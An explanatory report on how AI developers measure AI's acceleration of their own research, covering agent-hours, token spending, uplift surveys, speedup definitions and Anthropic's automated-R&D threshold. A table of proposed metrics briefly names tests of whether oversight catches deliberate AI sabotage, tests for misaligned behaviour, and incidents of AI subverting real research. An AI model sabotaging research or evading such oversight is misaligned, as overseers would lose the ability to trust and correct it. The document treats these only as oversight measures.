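# Metrics for reporting how much AI accelerates a developer's own research

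## What these metrics are for and what there is to measure

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own models to help build the next ones. Much of this work is done by agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Metrics of AI research acceleration describe how much of the research these systems do and how much faster it goes as a result. Most people would like to know the research speedup factor, which is how many times faster a developer's AI progress runs than it would without AI assistance, with other inputs unchanged. Nobody can observe this factor directly, because it compares the company with a hypothetical version of itself working without AI. Published figures mostly cover things developers can observe, such as how long their agents ran, how much code was produced, what their staff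 think and how good the finished models are.

Interest in the figures comes largely from a possible feedback loop, in which AI systems improve software, leading to more capable systems that improve it further. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider at least some speed-up plausible, though a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The experts there disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, but broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible. The report adds that it could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

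### How a frontier model gets better

Developers improve frontier models, the most capable models of their day, through many separate changes, such as cleaner training data or a more efficient training algorithm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the steps involved in such a change. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge whether it works and build the infrastructure to test it at scale. They catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and they put the successful ideas into a core training run, the large run that produces the model. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

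The main inputs are researchers, compute and data. Toner and colleagues divide the human work into scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting odd results and allocating compute, and engineers' tasks, such as writing experiment code, fixing bugs and watching runs for crashes. Compute is used for experiments, training and inference (running trained models, including the agents). AI can also produce data. One employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

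When Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed AI researchers in 2024, they described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation took the time. In June 2026 the group published a much finer breakdown, Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), modelled on the database that economists use to split American jobs into tasks. It has six phases:

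- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

These are divided into more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI rated each one from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. It acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

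OpenAI used the six phases to sort the text its researchers' agents generated in 2026. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. Attendance fell at some teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The agents' skill is uneven even within engineering. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

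### Five kinds of metric and one invented improvement

Suppose a researcher suspects that the training data contain too many near-copies of the same web pages, and that removing them would let a model learn more from the same compute. She asks agents to build a filter. They write most of the code, launch 40 small training runs and monitor them overnight. The agents' analysis shows a large gain, but she notices that the filtered models trained for longer than the unfiltered ones. She corrects the comparison, the agents run ten more experiments, and the gain is smaller but still there. This takes her one working week. Her team adopts the filter for the next core training run, which starts five weeks later.

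Input metrics count the AI labour and compute that went into the research. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, so if the agents ran for 160 hours in total, they worked 20 agent-workdays against her five workdays, a ratio of four to one. OpenAI's actual ratio for its research organisation was 3.1 in mid-August 2026. This ratio measures effort rather than output, so an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full agent-workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, mistakenly described OpenAI's ratio as more than "three days of research output" for each human day.

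Activity metrics cover the code and the experiments. Here they would show perhaps 3,000 lines of merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase), 90% of it written by agents, and 50 experiments. Ten of those experiments were needed only because the first comparison was wrong, so the mistake raised the count.

Measuring people's productivity requires asking researchers or running a trial. If a researcher guesses that a week's work with AI would have taken three weeks by hand, her answer implies a researcher uplift of three, meaning that she produces three times as much useful work with AI as without it, ignoring limits on compute. A controlled trial randomly assigns comparable tasks to be done with or without AI and times both. It costs far more but does not depend on researchers' guesses.

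Autonomy is how much the agents do without a researcher's involvement. If she hands over twelve tasks and has to step in on three, the intervention rate is 25%. If she reads a third of the agents' code before using it, the review ratio for code is one third. At OpenAI, in the six months before its September account, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

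Outcome metrics measure the models themselves. The new model might reach its predecessor's score with 5% less training compute, which is a gain in compute efficiency. It might also score higher on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. But the core run was five weeks away, so the filter would still have been ready if the researcher had worked alone for three weeks. Although the agents did most of the labour and, by her own estimate, tripled her speed, the same model would have come out on the same day without them. Any acceleration has to come from what she did with the two weeks she saved.

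For this reason it helps to distinguish activity from outcomes, which developers do not always do. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and puts lines of code, experiments and a capability index under outputs. Researchers do produce code and experiments, but these are closer to inputs to the company's progress.

### Who uses the figures

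Developers need these metrics to apply their own safety rules. As Chan and colleagues explain, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI has one for models whose effect equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. These criteria require different evidence. Anthropic's threshold concerns outcomes, measured against a baseline period treated as the time before AI helped much. OpenAI's concerns people's productivity, and a company could in principle cross it while compute or slow decisions kept overall progress near its old pace.

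Outside evaluators use the figures to test a developer's claims. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team drew on internal results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same work, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its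 early-warning threshold.

A government might use such figures to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in research, or where to set a regulatory threshold. Few laws address these questions yet. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but Toner and colleagues judged that neither this act nor the European Union's code of practice did much to reveal how automated the research is. They also warned that stricter requirements might lead companies that now share information informally to give their lawyers more say over what they disclose.

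The public gets the figures last and in the shortest form. OpenAI says it publishes partly to inform public debate, and argues that the law should require companies to track their progress publicly. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Scripps News left out the restriction to well-defined tasks in the summary line of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which described Anthropic as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Lorica counts that restriction among the important limits of the estimate.

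### The GovAI framework and CSET's indicators

Chan and colleagues published the fullest proposal for what to collect, a set of 14 metrics, in March 2026. They separate the extent of automation from its effects on AI progress and on oversight, by which they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They are concerned about a gap between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, for instance by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more code and decisions than people can review.

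| Metric | Bears on |
|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on tests of AI research tasks | extent, progress |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, humans and mixed teams | extent, progress, oversight |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage by AI | oversight |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | oversight |
| 5. Gains in compute efficiency | extent, progress |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | extent, progress, oversight |
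| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | extent, oversight |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | extent, oversight |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | oversight |
| 10. Incidents of AI subverting real research | oversight |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | extent, progress, oversight |
| 12. Division of compute among activities | extent |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | extent |
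| 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | extent, oversight |

None of the 14 metrics is a plain count of code or experiments, though developers can gather those counts most easily. Commits (saved code changes) appear only as one possible proxy for the performance of individual researchers. Chan and colleagues also recommend reading several metrics together. For example, the meaning of growing AI use in high-stakes decisions depends on whether defects in AI-produced work are falling or rising.

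The extent of automation can be a poor guide to the pace of research progress. A company might automate nearly all its research tasks and still have to wait for people to do one thing, such as set the overall direction. Measures of extent would then be high, but progress would continue at an ordinary pace. If AI later took over that last activity, progress could jump while the measures of extent barely moved. Most of the 14 metrics also lag, since they measure automation that has already happened.

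CSET's list is looser and has three groups: broad AI capabilities, benchmarks for AI research tasks, and signs from inside companies, such as the size of the tasks that staff delegate or the gap between internal and public models. The workshop marked three indicators as both valuable and feasible to collect now: AI's ability to complete tasks that take people a long time, direct measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions.

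### Why benchmark scores are not enough

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, are the most plentiful evidence. One advantage over company records is that a capability usually appears in tests before a company uses it widely. But a score shows only what a model can do under test conditions, not whether researchers give the model that work, how much they correct afterwards, or whether company rules allow an agent to start a large training run on its own.

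The tests also cover the easier part of the job. Most concern software engineering, and Toner and colleagues knew of none for generating research ideas or for strategy and leadership. A typical test task is fine-tuning a small language model, which Epoch AI contrasts with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. Chan and colleagues also identify technical faults: test questions can leak into training data, results depend on the software around the model, and models reach the top of the scale, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

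Test results can differ widely from effects on real work. In an early case, METR (2025) measured a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaning roughly that it could handle test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Yet AI tools slowed people down in METR's trial with working software developers, where many of the tasks were also about an hour long. METR suspected that automatic scoring was part of the explanation, because models may do best on tasks that a program can grade, and a program can't grade much of real work.

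## Defining the speedup factor

The researcher with the data filter worked three times as fast as she would have by hand, but the new model came out on the same day as it would have otherwise. Her company could truthfully report either a threefold speedup or none. People who disagree about such a figure are often imagining different versions of the company without AI. Before using a figure, it helps to know what is removed in the comparison, what is held fixed, and what is supposed to be faster.

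| Measure | What it compares | Taken away | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | Time to finish one task without AI and with it | AI, for that task | The task, the person, all other tools |
| Researcher uplift | Useful work from one researcher with AI and without it | AI | Hours, skill and colleagues; compute never runs short |
| Serial labour acceleration | The company today, and one without AI whose staff work N times faster | All AI, or all AI since 2020 | Number of staff, compute |
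| Parallel labour acceleration | The company today, and one without AI that has N times the staff | All AI | Mix of skills, compute |
| Progress multiplier | Algorithmic progress in a week with AI and without it | AI | Staff, compute for experiments |
| Progress relative to a baseline | The recent rate of improvement and an earlier one | Nothing | Nothing: staff, compute and AI all change |

### Tasks, people and whole companies

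A speedup on one task, such as fixing a bug, is the easiest to measure, because similar people can do similar tasks with and without AI. It is a poor guide to the speedup across a job in which people choose their own tasks, because researchers with agents start doing things they would never have bothered to do by hand. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives examples from his own workplace, such as a colleague who redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If an agent helps someone build a dashboard in one hour instead of twenty, the speedup on that task is twentyfold, but if the dashboard then saves only ten minutes of work, the researcher has lost fifty minutes overall.

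The same problem affects some company-wide figures. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt lists several meanings of "productivity uplift", including current work acceleration, which is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. But employees may have done much of that work only because AI made it quick.

Researcher uplift avoids this by comparing the value of the work, so the researcher without AI can pick different tasks. Nobody can measure the value of research directly, so Greenblatt converts it into time. He imagines offering the company a trade. It gives up all AI assistance, or keeps only the AI of 2020, and in return everyone works N times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, without burning out. The company's serial labour acceleration is the N at which it would be indifferent to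 the trade. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pictures a tenfold gain as a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Kwa treats serial labour acceleration as the same quantity as researcher uplift, which is reasonable if the uplift covers the whole job rather than only the coding.

In Greenblatt's parallel version, the company gets more people instead of faster ones. A team of ten is usually less useful than one person working ten times as fast, because the ten have to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others. The same help from AI is therefore a larger number when expressed as extra staff. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched its current speedup by hiring any number of people. If it could not have, the parallel figure would not exist. When AI does 90% of the work, a tenth is left for people,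 but Greenblatt considers this far less useful than a tenfold speedup, depending on how one counts the work.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025, measures the speed of the research itself with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments, so a researcher who writes code ten times faster and then waits for a computing cluster makes progress much less than ten times faster. It excludes gains from training on more compute, so it is narrower than the research speedup factor for all AI progress, although people often use the two terms interchangeably.

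Most of these definitions leave open how long the company gets to adjust to losing its AI. If it lost its agents overnight, engineers would face code that nobody had read, and the OpenAI team that stopped holding office hours for broken experiments would have to resume them. Given a year, the company could hire engineers and choose projects that need less code, so it would lose less. The effect on model releases would instead grow over time. Next month's release would probably appear on time because the research behind it is already finished, but later releases would be delayed. Anyone who asks staff how much slower they would be without AI should therefore specify how long after losing it.

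### Removing AI and looking back

Comparing progress with an earlier period requires a unit of progress, usually effective compute, which combines larger training runs and better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defined it for a 2025 survey of forecasters. Under this definition, the gain from an older model to a newer one is how much more compute the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model using the algorithms of their own day, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms were twice as efficient, the gain is fourfold.

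Effective compute grows by multiplication, so doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly growth factor. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace gives an 81-fold gain, because two years of ninefold growth happen in one. METR asked survey participants about a tripled pace, meaning two years with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Even with this comparison, METR saw signs that some participants had understood the idea differently. It is also hard to judge when two very different models have "the same performance", and METR resorted to an imaginary panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value.

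Comparing the pace of research today with its pace in the past can give a very different speedup from comparing it with what today's pace would be without AI. The most obvious reason is that other inputs grow. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year. He calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would go 5.1 times faster. AI would account for only a factor of two, and the extra compute for the rest.

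AI may also have been helping during the baseline period. If it made research 1.2 times faster then and makes it 2.4 times faster now, with everything else equal, comparing the two periods shows a doubling, but removing AI today would cut the pace by more than half.

Model scores also lag, because they reflect research that people did months ago with weaker AI. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report published with the new model), Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused a faster trend, the evidence would be of acceleration by earlier models rather than the new one. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

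Diminishing returns can further widen the gap between the two comparisons. Research input is a level, such as useful hours worked each week, while progress is a rate of growth, and later improvements usually take more work to find. Suppose each doubling of compute efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, and a company's effort also grows 1.5-fold every year. The company then gets one doubling a year. If AI permanently triples its effort in a single step, on top of the usual growth, the company gets 2.2 doublings in the first year, then 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2 in the next three, and its pace gradually returns towards one a year. It ends up permanently ahead of where it would have been without AI, by about 2.7 doublings.

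In the fourth year, this company is improving its algorithms only 1.2 times as fast as it did before AI, because the easy improvements have gone. If it lost its AI that year, its effort would fall by two thirds, and so would its pace. The speedup is therefore 1.2 relative to the company's pace before AI, but three relative to its pace that year without AI. It is also 1.2 relative to a company that never had AI, since that company would still have easier improvements to find.

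To keep making two doublings a year, the company in this example would need its effort to grow 2.25-fold annually instead of 1.5-fold, so the boost from AI would have to grow by half every year. Cotra similarly argues that Anthropic's uplift from AI must keep rising to sustain a faster pace, because its human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate.

AI that improves AI might supply that growth automatically. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) modelled whether this feedback loop would outpace diminishing returns once AI can do all the research. They estimated that software had been improving faster than the research effort behind it had been growing, which in their model means that progress keeps accelerating. They used the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort and acknowledge that software progress is very hard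 to measure, so the conclusion depends on two uncertain growth rates.

### Converting labour into progress

A figure for researcher uplift can still be turned into a rough figure for progress at a given moment. Greenblatt begins with a case in which the answer is clear. If everyone at a company worked N times faster and the company also had N times as much compute for experiments, its research would go N times faster. Speeding up the people alone must give less. He proposes:

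speedup = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so when both inputs grow by the same factor, the formula gives that factor. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas production function. Isolating the effect of AI means keeping compute the same in both worlds, so the second term equals one and drops out.

With an exponent of 0.55, doubling the speed of research takes a labour acceleration of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code output that its researchers were producing 2.83 times as much useful work, which implies a research speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77.

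Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement rather than estimating them statistically. He also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible", and acknowledges that they make a big difference. The form of the equation is uncertain too. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Cobb-Douglas assumes, a shortage of experiments limits the benefit of extra labour sooner. He would trust the equation only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

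Another complication, which Kwa's calculation leaves out, is that Greenblatt means the equation to cover only algorithmic progress. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. A fourfold labour acceleration makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times faster, but overall progress only about 1.75 times faster (two thirds of 2.15, plus one third). Doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3.

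| Labour exponent | Algorithmic speedup from 2.83x labour | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 1.68x | 4x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

Kwa compared his 3.5 directly with Anthropic's safety threshold, which requires the growth of capabilities as a whole to double. By Greenblatt's accounting, 5.3 is the figure to compare with that threshold, and Kwa's 2.83 would mean that overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast, rather than 1.77 times.

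Cotra reaches a similar range by a slightly different method. She estimates that algorithmic improvements would have to come perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for software to double the pace of overall progress, and she widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the required labour acceleration is the square of that number, between 4 and 9. She thinks Anthropic would by now need a labour acceleration of about 10, after several months of faster progress have used up the easier ideas.

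Greenblatt reads the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as requiring about eight. The figures are close but far from independent. Greenblatt describes his equation as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, and he helped Cotra with hers.

### The claimed fourfold gain at Anthropic

Greenblatt's objection to the Mythos Preview system card is based on this conversion. In the card, Anthropic reported that surveyed staff put their productivity gain from the model at about fourfold, a result it took seriously and found consistent with its own experience. It also said that doubling overall progress in this way would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or around fortyfold.

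Greenblatt replied that if the fourfold gain was a serial labour acceleration, AI was already making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling in its threshold. He would then have cut his median forecast from about four years to 1.3 for AI that automates coding, and from five years to 2.5 for AI that matches human researchers. Most of that change would come from learning that the models were already more capable than he had thought, and less of it from expecting faster progress afterwards.

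But he thought a true fourfold acceleration was very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess was a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Under his equation, a factor of 1.55 speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than 1.2. He suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the first factor closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The fortyfold requirement is harder to explain. A fortyfold labour acceleration would no more than double overall progress only if the labour exponent were about 0.25, which is below even the lowest value Greenblatt finds plausible. Anthropic may have been using an unpublished model in which compute limits research much more severely, or its staff may have been reporting something looser than a serial labour acceleration, such as how much faster they finished the tasks they happened to be doing. A fourfold answer could then be consistent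 with quite modest progress, but it would be little help in deciding how close the company was to its threshold. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and explain what it meant by uplift.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed over time. When Anthropic first separated out a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in March 2025, it used the 2018 to 2024 baseline that Chan and colleagues quote. It estimated the pace in those years at about 35-fold a year in effective compute, so a doubling meant roughly a thousandfold gain in one year. The version of July 2026 has no fixed dates. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a dramatic acceleration for reasons that likely relate to automation. Such an acceleration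 has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

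The rate-of-progress condition combines the two kinds of comparison by requiring progress at twice the higher of the two rates. If research ideas are becoming harder to find, the pace Anthropic would expect without AI may have fallen below its past best, in which case progress has to be twice the past best. The causal condition is much easier to satisfy because a substantial contribution from AI only has to be plausible. Anthropic also notes that doubling the rate of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs need not double the rate. It does not specify a confidence level for either condition or a particular measure of overall capabilities.

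Those omissions became important once the estimates approached two. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

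Cotra argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on observation. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and had not seen the unredacted version. She took METR's estimate that the pace had doubled as satisfying the rate-of-progress condition. METR also thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, which is a much stronger claim than saying this is plausible.

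Cotra's case on the cause is strong, especially since Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The doubling itself is less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate from Anthropic's capability index as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers capabilities as a whole. METR's baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, also may not match Anthropic's. If Anthropic had an earlier and faster stretch of three model generations, the true ratio would be lower. If AI was already helping substantially in 2025, it would be higher. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable given a best guess near two, but someone who wanted high confidence could reasonably say that Anthropic had not yet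 observed a doubling.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion on different grounds four days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the document Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In the November 2 version, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 10 version, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research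 is heading.

One good reason to let expectations count is that the research behind benchmark scores is already over by the time they establish a faster trend, so safety measures that depended on the scores would arrive late. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Zinner notes that its redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts of future models' scores. Outsiders can therefore examine at least some of the evidence for Cotra's conclusion but hardly any for Anthropic's.

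## Counting AI labour in agent-hours, tokens and compute

Logs record when agents ran and how much text they produced, so a developer can count its AI labour more easily than almost anything else about its research. The count depends heavily on the unit and on choices such as how to treat subagents (agents that another agent starts to handle part of its task).

| Unit | What the logs record | What the developer has to decide | What can move the figure when useful work stays the same |
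|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | When each agent started and stopped | Whether waiting counts; whether subagents count separately | Faster models, slower experiments |
| Agents at once | How many agents' sessions overlapped | Peak or average, and over what period | Software that splits tasks among subagents automatically |
| Tokens | Pieces of text the model read and wrote | Output only, or input too; whether hidden reasoning counts | Longer reasoning, wordier models |
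| Spending at list prices | Tokens, multiplied by each model's public price | Which price list to use | Price cuts, a switch to a dearer model |
| Share of compute | Chip time for each job | Which jobs count as internal inference | Larger training runs, changes in customer demand |

Failed runs are a problem for every unit. It makes sense to include them, because the human workdays on the other side of a comparison also include failures. But a bug that makes an agent retry the same step all night adds a lot of labour to the count, so a developer should also report failed runs separately. Research staff may also use agents for tasks unrelated to research, such as drafting a performance review. A developer can count everything its research staff do with agents, which is simple, or try to sort the sessions by purpose, which is more accurate but requires a classifier that makes its own mistakes.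 Counts can also be incomplete. OpenAI says its usage figures include most but not all of its researchers' agent use, because their tools change quickly. If it later connects a missing tool to its logs, the count will rise even if nobody is using agents more.

### Running time and agents at once

The researcher with the data filter had agents monitor 40 training runs overnight. Suppose one agent checked the runs every ten minutes for ten hours, and each check took 30 seconds. The agent was active for half an hour in total, so counting the whole session gives 20 times as much labour as counting only the active time. Similarly, if an agent starts four subagents and waits an hour for them to finish, a developer could record one, four or five agent-hours.

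eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts OpenAI's mid-August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. Since an agent can run all day and night, a single agent that never stops produces three agent-workdays a day. The August ratio therefore amounts to little more than one agent running constantly for each researcher at work. It was still a rapid change, because before June the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's. The human side of the ratio is also a convention. If researchers actually worked ten hours a day, the ratio would be about 2.5.

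The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a newer OpenAI figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day for October. This is nearly double the August figure, but the two may have different denominators. If the October average covers all seven days of the week and researchers work five, it equals about eight agent-workdays per human workday. If it leaves out people who did not use agents, it overstates the average for the whole organisation. The Rundown AI also describes it as an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday, but does not say when that was.

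Agent-hours can fall when agents get better. A model that works twice as fast finishes the same tasks in half the agent-hours, and the ratio rises again only if researchers give it more work.

The number of agents running at once shows how far researchers have changed the way they work, since someone with six agents has to manage them. OpenAI measures this by each researcher's daily peak, including subagents. In October, more than two thirds of its researchers had an average daily peak of at least four. But a peak can be very short. If an agent checking a document starts four subagents for one minute, that day's peak is at least four. An average is harder to inflate this way. In October, a typical researcher's agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays, or 45.6 hours, in each 24-hour day, an average of 1.9 agents at a time.

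Other concurrency figures use different thresholds and periods. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found in logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Counting by day would give a lower figure, because a user's weekly peak is at least as high as their peak on any day that week.

### Tokens and list prices

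A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Token counts measure processing better than running time does, because an agent produces no tokens while it waits for an experiment. But agents reread much of their earlier work at each step, so the total count of input and output tokens can be many times the output count alone.

Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that the company's median researcher generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. The 50-fold increase in tokens does not imply a 50-fold increase in AI labour, because moving the same job from a chatbot to an agent can multiply the tokens. A chatbot answers a question once, whereas an agent writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Using a model that reasons longer before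 acting can also multiply the tokens.

Token counts also give a distorted picture of which work AI is doing. High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, but advice to abandon a line of research might take one paragraph, while the code for one experiment might take thousands of lines. Agents could therefore influence many important decisions even if planning remained a small share of their tokens.

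Multiplying the tokens by each model's public price gives a dollar figure that roughly adjusts for quality, since more capable models usually cost more. OpenAI uses the API prices that outside customers pay to run its models from their own software, not the costs it bears when its own researchers use the models.

| OpenAI's figures for 2026 | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher |
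| Median researcher's use at API prices | More than $600 a day | $2,400 a day |
| Heavy users | More than $7,000 a day at the 90th percentile | Up to $23,000 a day among top researchers |

The last October figure comes from Udinmwen and may not refer to the 90th percentile, so it does not show that heavy use tripled. Use is very uneven either way. In August, at least a tenth of researchers used $7,000 or more a day and another 40% used at least $600, so the average was at least $940 a day, well above the median. A minority of heavy users could account for most of a total such as the 3.1 agent-workdays. This is a good reason to publish a median alongside any total.

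The median quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, but the growth may not have been smooth. Willison (2026), commenting on OpenAI's chart, noted that the median stayed around $150 to $165 into July and then jumped to about $600. He guessed that researchers had gained access to a new model. If he is right, some of the jump could come from a higher price per token or longer runs, and some from researchers giving a better model more work, but we can't tell how much from the dollar figure alone.

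Over longer periods, falling prices have the opposite effect. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A developer that always used the cheapest model of a fixed quality would have ended up spending over 90% less on the same work. Economists adjust for inflation by valuing every year's output at the same prices, and a developer could similarly apply one price list to all its tokens, though it would have to choose prices for models that didn't exist when the list was set. Publishing token counts by model would let readers adjust for prices themselves, but staff can still use extra tokens on purpose if their managers reward heavy use.

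### How much human work an agent-hour replaces

None of these units measures how much human work the agents save. An agent might write a script in 20 minutes that would take a person an hour, so that each agent-hour replaces three hours of human work. Another might spend a night watching a training run that nobody would have stayed up to watch, and save someone a few minutes the next morning.

At OpenAI's August ratio, 100 researchers would have agents running for 310 agent-workdays each day. If each agent-hour replaces 0.1 hours of human work, the agents add the equivalent of 31 researcher-days each day. They add 155 if it replaces 0.5 hours and 930 if it replaces three hours. The same running time could therefore increase the organisation's labour by anywhere from 31% to 930%.

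One way to estimate the replacement rate is to judge how long the successful tasks would have taken a person, subtract the time researchers spent giving instructions and checking results, and divide by all the agent-hours, including those spent on failures. If 20 agent-hours produced work that would have taken a person 12 hours and needed two hours of supervision, the rate is 0.5.

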